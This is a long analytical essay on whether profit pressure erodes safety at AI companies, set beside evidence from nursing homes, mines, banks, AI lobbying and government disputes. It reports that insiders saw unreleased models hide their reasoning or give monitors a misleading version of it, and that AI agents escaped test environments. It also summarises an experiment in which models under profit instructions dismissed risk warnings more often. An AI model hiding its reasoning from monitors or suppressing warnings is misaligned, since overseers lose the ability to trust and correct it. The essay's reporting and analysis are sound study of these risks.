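### Staff who doubt that their strongest models can be released

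In November 2026, employees of AI companies told Mills that their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Researchers had seen some of the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

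Employees were also debating a compromise in which companies would use future frontier models internally but not release them. This would stop criminals from buying access. It would also cost companies much less than not training the models, because they could still get much of the commercial benefit by using the models to write code and help design their successors.

Holding back a model's release may also improve safety less than it seems to, since unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic wrote in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the same reply, the company said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, but it did not give the length or cost of the delay. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements.

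Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. But another researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, informing executives about the risks would not be enough, because they may already be worried.

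More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news report but a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. However, by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatures are evidence of widespread worry, but they cannot show whether executives will choose profit, as Mills's sources fear, and no published decision has settled that question yet.

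### Which decisions become public

The public may hear more about a company's bad safety decisions than its good ones. An employee who objects to a rushed launch has a reason to tell a reporter, while one who persuades a manager to drop a dangerous feature usually has nothing to complain about and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. For example, if a company rushes ten products and quietly delays ten others, and the public learns of half the rushed products and a tenth of the delays, it will hear of five bad decisions and one good one.

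Companies announce only some of their cautious decisions, and they choose which ones. OpenAI, for example, gave Axios the first news that it was slowing Astra. The least visible decisions are probably the small ones made early, such as removing unprompted messages from the first draft of a study assistant. The cases below are therefore a poor guide to how often companies put safety first, but each can still be judged on its own evidence.

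| Case | Cost of the cautious choice | Evidence of an incentive effect | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI releases a flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Probably small: a later update | Moderate: user measurements outweighed testers' doubts | Weak tests and sincere trust in users' ratings |
| OpenAI declares a "Code Orange", October 2025 | Slower growth in users | Strong for the pursuit of growth, weak for any loosening of safeguards | Competition |
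| OpenAI fails to provide the promised computing power, 2023–24 | Large at first, smaller each year | Moderate: leaders reportedly refused repeated requests | Shortage of chips and conflict among leaders |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Potentially very large | Weak to moderate: profit and rivalry are hard to separate | Fear of less careful competitors |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown loss of sales | Weak evidence against | Publicity and fear of lawsuits |
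| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Two weeks or more of delay, plus continuing monitoring costs | Moderate evidence against the strong form of the argument | A public incident and the need to keep researchers |
| OpenAI pauses again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A missed October release | Weak to moderate evidence against the strong form | Public embarrassment and pressure from lawmakers |
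| Staff fear the release of the strongest models, November 2026 | Possibly very large | Weak: a prediction about executives | Honest disagreement about the risk |

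## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

Cases at AI companies, such as OpenAI's release of a flattering ChatGPT update, cannot show what the same people would have done under other incentives, such as different bonuses or growth targets. Studies of other industries come closer because they cover many companies whose owners, pay or profit targets differ or change over time. Companies seldom make such changes at random, so each study depends on finding a fair comparison.

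### Workplace injuries and profit forecasts

Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop even if it misses the forecast narrowly. eBay's share price fell by 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects a narrow miss can cut spending on training or make people work faster to try to avoid it.

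*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecast with injuries at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The study used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others (OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*). That is about 12% more injuries for the same number of workers.

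The comparison helps to rule out the explanation that companies in difficulty simply have more accidents. If that were the reason, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most, and they did not. At the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, more injuries were also associated with spending cuts and higher output per worker.

The main weakness is that the data cannot show what managers intended. A busy few months might tire workers and also lift profit just above the forecast, even if no one sacrificed safety to reach it. Attention from analysts is not always linked to more injuries, either. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, perhaps because analysts also notice bad management.

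### Stock options and product recalls

Stock options can encourage an executive to take more risk than shareholders would want. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak investigated whether companies have more product recalls when their chief executives receive many options. They studied 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011 (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). They compared the proportion of each one's pay that came from options over two years with recalls in the following year, counting only the two more serious classes of recall (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*).

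An increase in options from 25% to 75% of pay raised the probability of a recall by 35%, according to an article that Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes. That would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%.

Boards choose how to pay their chief executives, so stock options may not be the cause of the additional recalls. A board that wants bold decisions may hire a bold chief executive and also offer many options, and the company might have had more recalls however it paid them. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because companies that hide faults issue fewer recalls.

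The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives, and founders were "more or less immune" to it. Adam Wowak suggested that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders or co-founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, so the result is more relevant to Google and Microsoft. Options had also fallen from about half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15% to 20% by 2015. Many companies replaced them with shares, which lose value when a risky decision turns out badly.

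### Private equity in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Their purchases therefore let researchers observe what happens when the pressure for profit suddenly increases.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The data covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

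A simple comparison showed that deaths rose by about 2% after homes were purchased, relative to the change at other homes. But the purchased homes also began to admit healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care, so the researchers needed to compare patients who were equally ill.

They compared patients who lived at different distances from a nursing home owned by private equity. Most people choose a nursing home nearby, so patients who lived closer to one of these homes were more likely to go there, but they were about as ill as those who lived further away. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average. That implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

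Changes in staffing help to explain the result. Nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and deaths rose by a smaller percentage among the sickest patients than among healthier ones. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

The distance method accounts for which patients go to which home, but not for which homes private equity firms choose to buy. Deaths were not rising at those homes before the purchase, so the result is unlikely to be explained by homes that were already getting worse. The estimate also applies most directly to people who go to the nearest home, who may be less able than others to look for a better one.

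### Fewer injuries after other buyouts

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite pattern for workers. They linked government injury records to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared the companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the purchase to four years after. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group.

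The probability that a surprise inspection found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%, which suggests that safety improved and that the companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. The main weakness is again that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they may pick ones whose safety problems are easy to fix.

The two results may differ because harm is more expensive for the owner of a warehouse than for the owner of a nursing home. When a warehouse worker is injured, the employer loses working time, pays higher insurance premiums and may be fined, so an owner can make money by preventing the injury. A nursing home that cuts staff may lose very little, because the government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue and families seldom respond to published quality ratings. The decline in quality was concentrated in homes that relied more than most on Medicare.

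Caskey and Ozel's results fit this explanation. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions and in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. Pressure for profit seems to do the most damage where the company can leave others to bear the consequences.

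Another possible explanation, which Cohn and colleagues call speculative, is that the new owners are willing to wait longer for profits. Injuries fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure before the buyout, such as coverage by many analysts and shareholders who traded often. Injuries did not clearly fall at companies that had already been private, though that sample was small. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that owners sometimes expected profits to drop for two years while they invested in improvements.

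### Coal mines and nuclear plants

Most workplace injuries are minor, but coal mining provides evidence about rarer accidents because American inspectors record how likely each safety violation is to cause one. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 mines, some of which passed between private owners and companies listed on the stock market.

When a mine came under the ownership of a listed company, safety violations that could cause an accident but were unlikely to rose by nearly 57%. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. There was no sign that listed companies took more of the risks most likely to cause an accident. Output per hour rose by 13.2%, and safety worsened mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. A manager who skips a precaution against an unlikely accident will usually increase output without an accident happening.

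The change occurred only in years when coal prices fell. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers take risks to keep profits up. Owners do not list companies at random, so listed companies may differ from private ones in other ways. Comparing the same mine before and after a change of owner removes many of those differences, including those in coal type and mining method.

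The evidence from nuclear power is more reassuring. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014) found that these plants were no less safe than those that stayed with utilities, and may have become safer. A running reactor was very profitable, so owners had good reason to avoid accidents that would shut it down.

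The improvement is doubtful. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was statistically insignificant. The finding that safety did not get worse is more secure, but Hausman warned that it depended on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants, and might not apply to an owner who expected to close a plant soon anyway.

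| Setting | Change in incentives | Change in safety | Who bears the cost of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed companies (Caskey and Ozel) | Profit just reaches the forecast | Injuries about 12% higher | Workers, and partly the employer |
| Food and medical companies (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak) | Options rise from 25% to 75% of the chief executive's pay | Recalls 35% more likely | Customers, and partly the company |
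| Nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Private equity buys the home | Deaths 11% higher | Mostly patients |
| Listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | Private equity buys the company | Injuries 11% to 15% lower | Workers, and partly the employer |
| Coal mines (Gilje and Wittry) | A listed company takes over | Violations linked to unlikely accidents 57% higher | Miners, and partly the company |
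| Nuclear plants (Hausman) | Owners sell power in a competitive market | No worse, perhaps better | The owner for a shutdown, mostly the public for a disaster |

### Deferred bonuses and clawback at banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make bankers' pay depend on how their decisions turned out years later. A bank that defers a bonus pays part of it over several years. If losses or misconduct emerge, a rule called malus lets the bank cancel the part it has not yet paid, and clawback lets it recover what it has paid. Suppose a bank defers £600,000 of a £1 million bonus, and the banker's misconduct comes to light before any of the deferred money is paid. The bank can cancel the £600,000 and demand the other £400,000 back.

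Economists disagree about how much bonuses contributed to the crisis. World Economic Forum (2015) cites one study that found no link between cash bonuses and the performance of American banks' shares in the crisis. Another found that chief executives' incentives to take risks helped predict how much risk their banks took the following year, especially at the largest banks.

Britain introduced its pay code in 2010. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, measured how much companies added to risk across the financial system. After 2010, this contribution rose for both banks and other British companies, but it rose less for banks. Banks also had more chief executives leave voluntarily. New rules were making banks hold more capital in the same period, so the pay code was not the only possible cause.

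*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment, which can separate the effects of pay from those of other rules. Malus and a cap on bonuses both reduced excessive risk-taking, but the cap worked less well when pay depended on beating other participants. Caps may therefore also work less well in companies where employees compete for promotion.

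Real banks can also weaken a pay rule by adjusting other parts of the package. Sakalauskaite and Harris examined six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. In 2016 regulators lengthened the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior staff. The total pay of those staff then rose more than their colleagues' pay, though some of them also took on new legal responsibilities that year, which may explain part of the rise. Their banks had been deferring slightly more of each bonus than the law required, and cut this extra amount by nearly half. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find in theoretical work that moderate deferral can encourage managers to control risk, but very strict requirements backfire.

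Britain removed its bonus cap in October 2023, which let researchers test the reverse change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), by David De Angelis and colleagues, compares British banks with those in the European Union, where the cap remained. Top managers' pay rose by about 17% relative to that of their EU counterparts. British banks borrowed more and became more exposed to market swings, but their risk of extreme losses did not rise significantly. Strict banking regulation may have kept that risk down, and two years is a short time to look for rare losses.

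Some large British banks must be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years, or ten in certain cases, according to WTW's *Malus and clawback* (2024). A period that long would matter at a technology company. In 2020, Meta's staff linked notifications to time spent, and the states' settlement came in 2026. A 2020 bonus deferred for three years would have been paid in full by then, but the company could still have reclaimed it under a seven-year clawback. Britain loosened its bonus rules in October 2025 by shortening deferral periods (ISS's *October 2025 UK bankers remuneration rules update*).

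### Executive pay tied to safety

Some companies outside banking also tie pay to safety. WTW reports that large British companies may now be able to reclaim pay after a serious safety failure. Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, based managers' pay partly on their safety records. It also changed many working practices, such as limiting forklifts to four miles an hour after one killed an employee, so its experience cannot show how much the pay scheme achieved by itself. A bonus for fewer injuries can also tempt managers to discourage people from reporting them.

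Microsoft is the clearest example among the large technology companies. Break-ins led it to tie senior leaders' pay to security, and from July 2024 cybersecurity counted for a third of the individual-performance part of their annual bonuses. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked for a smaller bonus that year and received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have had. But his total pay was about $79 million, most of it in shares, so the reduction cut his total pay by only about 6%.

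Even a larger deduction would address security failures that Microsoft's customers notice, not harm to strangers. Some investors want Meta to link pay to child safety, but this would have little effect on Zuckerberg, who takes almost no salary and no new shares. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish how it sets executive bonuses.

### Language models told to maximise profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) reports an experiment that varied an incentive directly, though its subjects were language models. Eight models from different developers were given the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one report containing an ambiguous warning and an employee's reassuring explanation of it. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that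 this was still too few to require telling the board.

So's experiment used three versions of the instructions. The first gave the model no objective. The second told it to maximise the company's profitability and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The third also listed the costs of each mistake. Each version was tested with three reports on eight models, with 50 repetitions of each combination, making 3,600 trials.

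Without a profit objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. With the basic profit instruction, the figure fell to 60.5%, a drop of about 167 warnings in 1,200 trials. It was 66% when the instructions listed the costs on both sides. Under the basic instruction, the models accepted the reassuring explanation and took no action more often, by 6.8 percentage points. They also rated the same risks as less severe, although more than 99% of their written reasoning mentioned the risk.

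The effect varied widely among the eight models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 21 percentage points more often under the profit instruction, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank to about 3 points when So let it reason for longer. All eight models were older or smaller than the best available in September 2026, so newer ones might behave differently.

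A further test on four models removed the warnings about the two kinds of mistake and varied only the objective. Telling the models to maximise growth increased dismissals by 9.7 points, and telling them to maximise profit increased dismissals by 8.3 points. Telling them to pursue safety made almost no difference.

A critic could reply that the models were only following instructions, but So answers that the safety instruction should then have made them more cautious. However, the models might already have been treating safety as a goal. It is also unclear how many of the lost warnings the board needed, because So chose cases where a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way. When a danger was obvious, every model reported it regardless of its instructions.

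The experiment tested how models behave under an instruction. The models had no salary, shares or promotion at stake, so their answers cannot show why a product manager plays down a fault. The result matters more directly to companies that use AI to review risks. If Meta automates most of its product risk reviews, as it planned to, a single sentence in a model's instructions about growth could make the system less likely to warn anyone.

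### Harms too rare to count

Researchers can compare injuries and deaths across thousands of workplaces, but they could not measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way. If five AI companies each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and pressure for profit doubled that chance to 2%, the chance of ten years without a disaster would fall from about 61% to 36%, so ten years without one would be unsurprising in either case.

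Studies of dangerous industries use warning signs instead, such as safety violations and emergency shutdowns, but the wrong sign can mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Cohn and colleagues recount that managers under pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. An inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Findings that ordinary injuries rise with profit forecasts or fall after buyouts are therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

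The coal study is more relevant, because it found that listed companies took more risk where accidents were unlikely. But mine inspectors can learn from a long record of accidents which violations can kill. AI companies have recorded escapes from test environments, but nobody knows how closely these escapes are related to the chance of a catastrophe.

The mechanism in the nursing home study applies to AI companies, but its 11% estimate does not. Patients seldom knew how good their care was, and the people harmed by a catastrophic AI failure might never have been customers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues from economic theory that markets do more to prevent small accidents involving a company's own products than catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has an interest in concluding that insurance could help.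 Limited liability also weakens the incentive to prevent catastrophes, since owners cannot lose more than their investment.

The nuclear result offers some hope that profit-seeking companies can manage a technology that can cause disasters. But American reactors have government inspectors on site and a regulator that can shut them down, and a shutdown costs the owners a great deal of money. An AI company under weaker supervision would not have the same reason to be careful.

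Deferred pay has a similar limit. Clawback is useful when a harm takes six years to emerge and the company still exists to recover the money, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe. A board could instead claw back pay after smaller failures, such as an AI agent's escape from a test environment. Executives would then lose money over events that do happen, but they would also have a reason to hide them.

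## How large these companies are beside states

Courts ordered Meta to pay large penalties in 2026, and two attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control of its business. The critics' fifth premise, that nothing outside an AI or social media company offsets the pressure for growth and profit inside it, is therefore false if taken literally. A defender of the premise can reply that such cases are exceptions because the biggest companies have outgrown most states. Whether that reply holds depends on how one measures size and on whether size gives companies the powers that states have.

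### Market value and national income

A company's market value and a country's gross domestic product (GDP) measure different things, though people often compare them to argue that a company is as big as a country. Market value is the price investors put, at one moment, on all the profit they expect over many years. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a single year. In October 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, became the first company worth $5 trillion. Germany's GDP was also about $5 trillion that year, but that does not mean Nvidia produced as much as Germany.

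Revenue is a flow, like GDP, but comparing the two can mislead because revenues count some value twice. If a baker buys £1 of flour from a miller and sells the loaf for £3, their sales total £4, though the public got only a £3 loaf. GDP avoids this by counting only the value each business adds, which for the baker is £2.

GDP measures the value added in a country, so the comparable figure for a company is its own value added. This is roughly its operating profit, plus its employees' pay, plus depreciation (the yearly loss in value of its equipment). In 2025 Meta had an operating profit of about $83 billion and depreciation of about $19 billion. If its 79,000 employees cost $400,000 each on average, their pay came to $32 billion and Meta's value added to about $134 billion, or half of New Zealand's GDP of about $260 billion. Meta's revenue was three-quarters of New Zealand's GDP and its market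 value was more than six times that GDP, but neither figure measures value added.

| Company | Market value | Revenue in a year | Estimated value added | Value added as a share of New Zealand's GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $3.8 trillion | $403 billion | $213 billion | 82% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $5 trillion (October 2025) | $216 billion | $146 billion | 56% |
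| Meta, 2025 | $1.7 trillion | $201 billion | $134 billion | 52% |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $1.76 trillion (first day of trading) | $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | About $3 billion before depreciation | 1% |

The estimates assume average pay of $330,000 at Alphabet and $300,000 at Nvidia, so they could be wrong by several billion dollars. Anthropic's figure is the least certain. The company pays others for most of its computing power, so its value added is roughly its staff's pay minus its operating loss. If 5,000 staff cost $1 million each, their pay is $5 billion a year. Subtracting a year of losses at the third-quarter rate of $567 million, or about $2.3 billion, leaves $2.7 billion. Investors value Anthropic as highly as Meta at the end of 2025 because of what they expect it to earn later.

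### The dispute over ranking companies with countries

*Top 200* (Anderson and Cavanagh, 2000) ranked companies by sales and countries by GDP, and reported that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman corrected the ranking by using companies' value added instead of sales, and found 37 corporations in the top 100, only two of them in the top 50. Those 37 still outranked most of the world's countries.

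*States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2017) compared companies' revenue with governments' revenue instead, and companies took most of the top 100 places. This is a fair comparison of how much money organisations collect. Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion was about four times the New Zealand government's, but less than 8% of the US federal government's $5.2 trillion. The comparison is less useful for judging how much an organisation can choose to spend, because Alphabet has to pay its staff and suppliers out of its revenue, just as a government has to pay for pensions and hospitals. A government can also raise its revenue by passing a law, while Alphabet depends on customers choosing to buy from it.

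Alphabet and Meta together spent about $163 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, not far below the roughly $200 billion a year that the US government spends on research and development. Much of what the companies built, though, is for serving customers. They spent about $118 billion on their own research and development, some 13 times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. The $118 billion includes a lot of ordinary product work. The gap matters here mostly because a government that wants to check a frontier model needs its own researchers and computers, and the companies can outbid it for both.

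### Whether technology companies are sovereign

*The Technopolar Moment* (2021), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, argues that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they make its rules and governments cannot easily control it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts without asking a court or a legislature. A better example came in 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and so helped decide where Ukraine's forces could fight.

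Stephen Walt, who studies international relations, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states still control territory and armed force, and that every company's staff and buildings are inside some state. China had demonstrated this in November 2020, when its regulators halted the $37 billion stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech.

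Walt's argument is stronger if sovereignty means having the final say. Meta decides what teenagers see on Instagram, but it has to change that if a court orders it to. But Bremmer is right that companies make most of these decisions first, and a state may take years to overrule them, if it ever does. That may be too late to prevent a harm that spreads within weeks.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

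Companies can also try to influence the people who would overrule them. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, more than any other technology company. On average, it earned more than that every four hours. Lobbyists also give legislators information, and on AI the companies know things that legislators cannot learn elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how many laws lobbying has weakened or prevented.

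*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker showing that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026. Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman helped fund, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

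The supporters of regulation spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used a different tracker, with a total of $72.3 million. Groups favouring safety rules or hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million of that, and groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million. This was partly a contest between AI companies. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and may also do better than its rivals under them. Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation protects established companies.

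The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, did not gain an ally from his defeat.

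After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest such sum was $4.8 million, which two groups linked to Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that on election day voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

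Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can name a factor that did not change their choice, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely.

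The industry's defeats are evidence against the idea that its money can buy elections when the public is paying attention, but they offer less evidence about its influence between elections. Public anger at Facebook was also widespread after 2016. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that the social media debate of that period never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, and that judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

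### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can demand changes. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

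Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court's account of the case for what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department.

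Corporate law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the difference to the companies' legal forms in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). OpenAI can present a military contract as income that its nonprofit parent will spend on good causes. Anthropic's trust takes no income from the company, so Anthropic has to justify a contract by its mission of developing AI safely. The explanation is plausible, but the two companies differ in many other ways, and Eldar and Ørberg acknowledge that OpenAI also negotiated over safety limits.

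Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that one of her main reasons was that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

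The second case went the other way when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court also found that the department had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The dissenting judge read the law more narrowly. In her view, a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not the kind of danger the law was meant to cover (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

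Lin's ruling remained in effect, but so did the exclusion that the appeals court had upheld. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

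Anthropic refused knowing what it risked, which is evidence against the strong form of the critics' argument. The size of the sacrifice is hard to estimate. The whole $200 million contract was worth about one day of the company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic was smaller when it refused in February, so the contract mattered more then. The designation also threatened its sales to military contractors.

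The case is awkward for the fifth premise. The state did restrain the company, but for keeping a limit on dangerous uses, so outside pressure does not always push towards safety. The department's defenders would answer that an elected government should decide how its army uses a lawful tool, and anyone troubled by Bremmer's account of private sovereignty has some reason to agree.

### The National Security Agency's request

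A later intervention pushed towards caution. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Officials also feared that China might steal the work.

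On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause but could not establish whether every company had agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

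In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

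That argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to continue would also make it. The statement lists real burdens, such as moving both companies' own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years early. But the companies would need to protect their own systems anyway, so this is weak evidence of whether they would give up valuable research at the government's request.

The government learned of the danger because the companies told it. Otherwise, the NSA might have found out much later, from its own researchers or from an attack. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly. He also reports that it sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This is a stronger check on AI companies than the public knew about. Because it is secret, outsiders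 cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly, or whether they would use it against a product that harms teenagers rather than the state.

### Which states can constrain which companies

The United States can constrain all six of these companies because their headquarters, senior staff and much of their computing power are there. It can also constrain their suppliers. In April 2025 it began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and within weeks Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. In June 2026 a government directive made Anthropic suspend two models. It is unclear how the government will use this power. Within one year, the same administration asked for a pause in code-breaking research, punished a company for limiting military use and ruled out slowing AI in general.

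The European Union has leverage because companies want to sell to its 450 million people, though it has no comparable hold over where they train their models. Its Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta in 2025. Europe brings in a little under a quarter of Meta's revenue, so leaving would cost Meta far more than paying the fine. The EU's main weakness is that the companies' home government can retaliate. Canada, for example, dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

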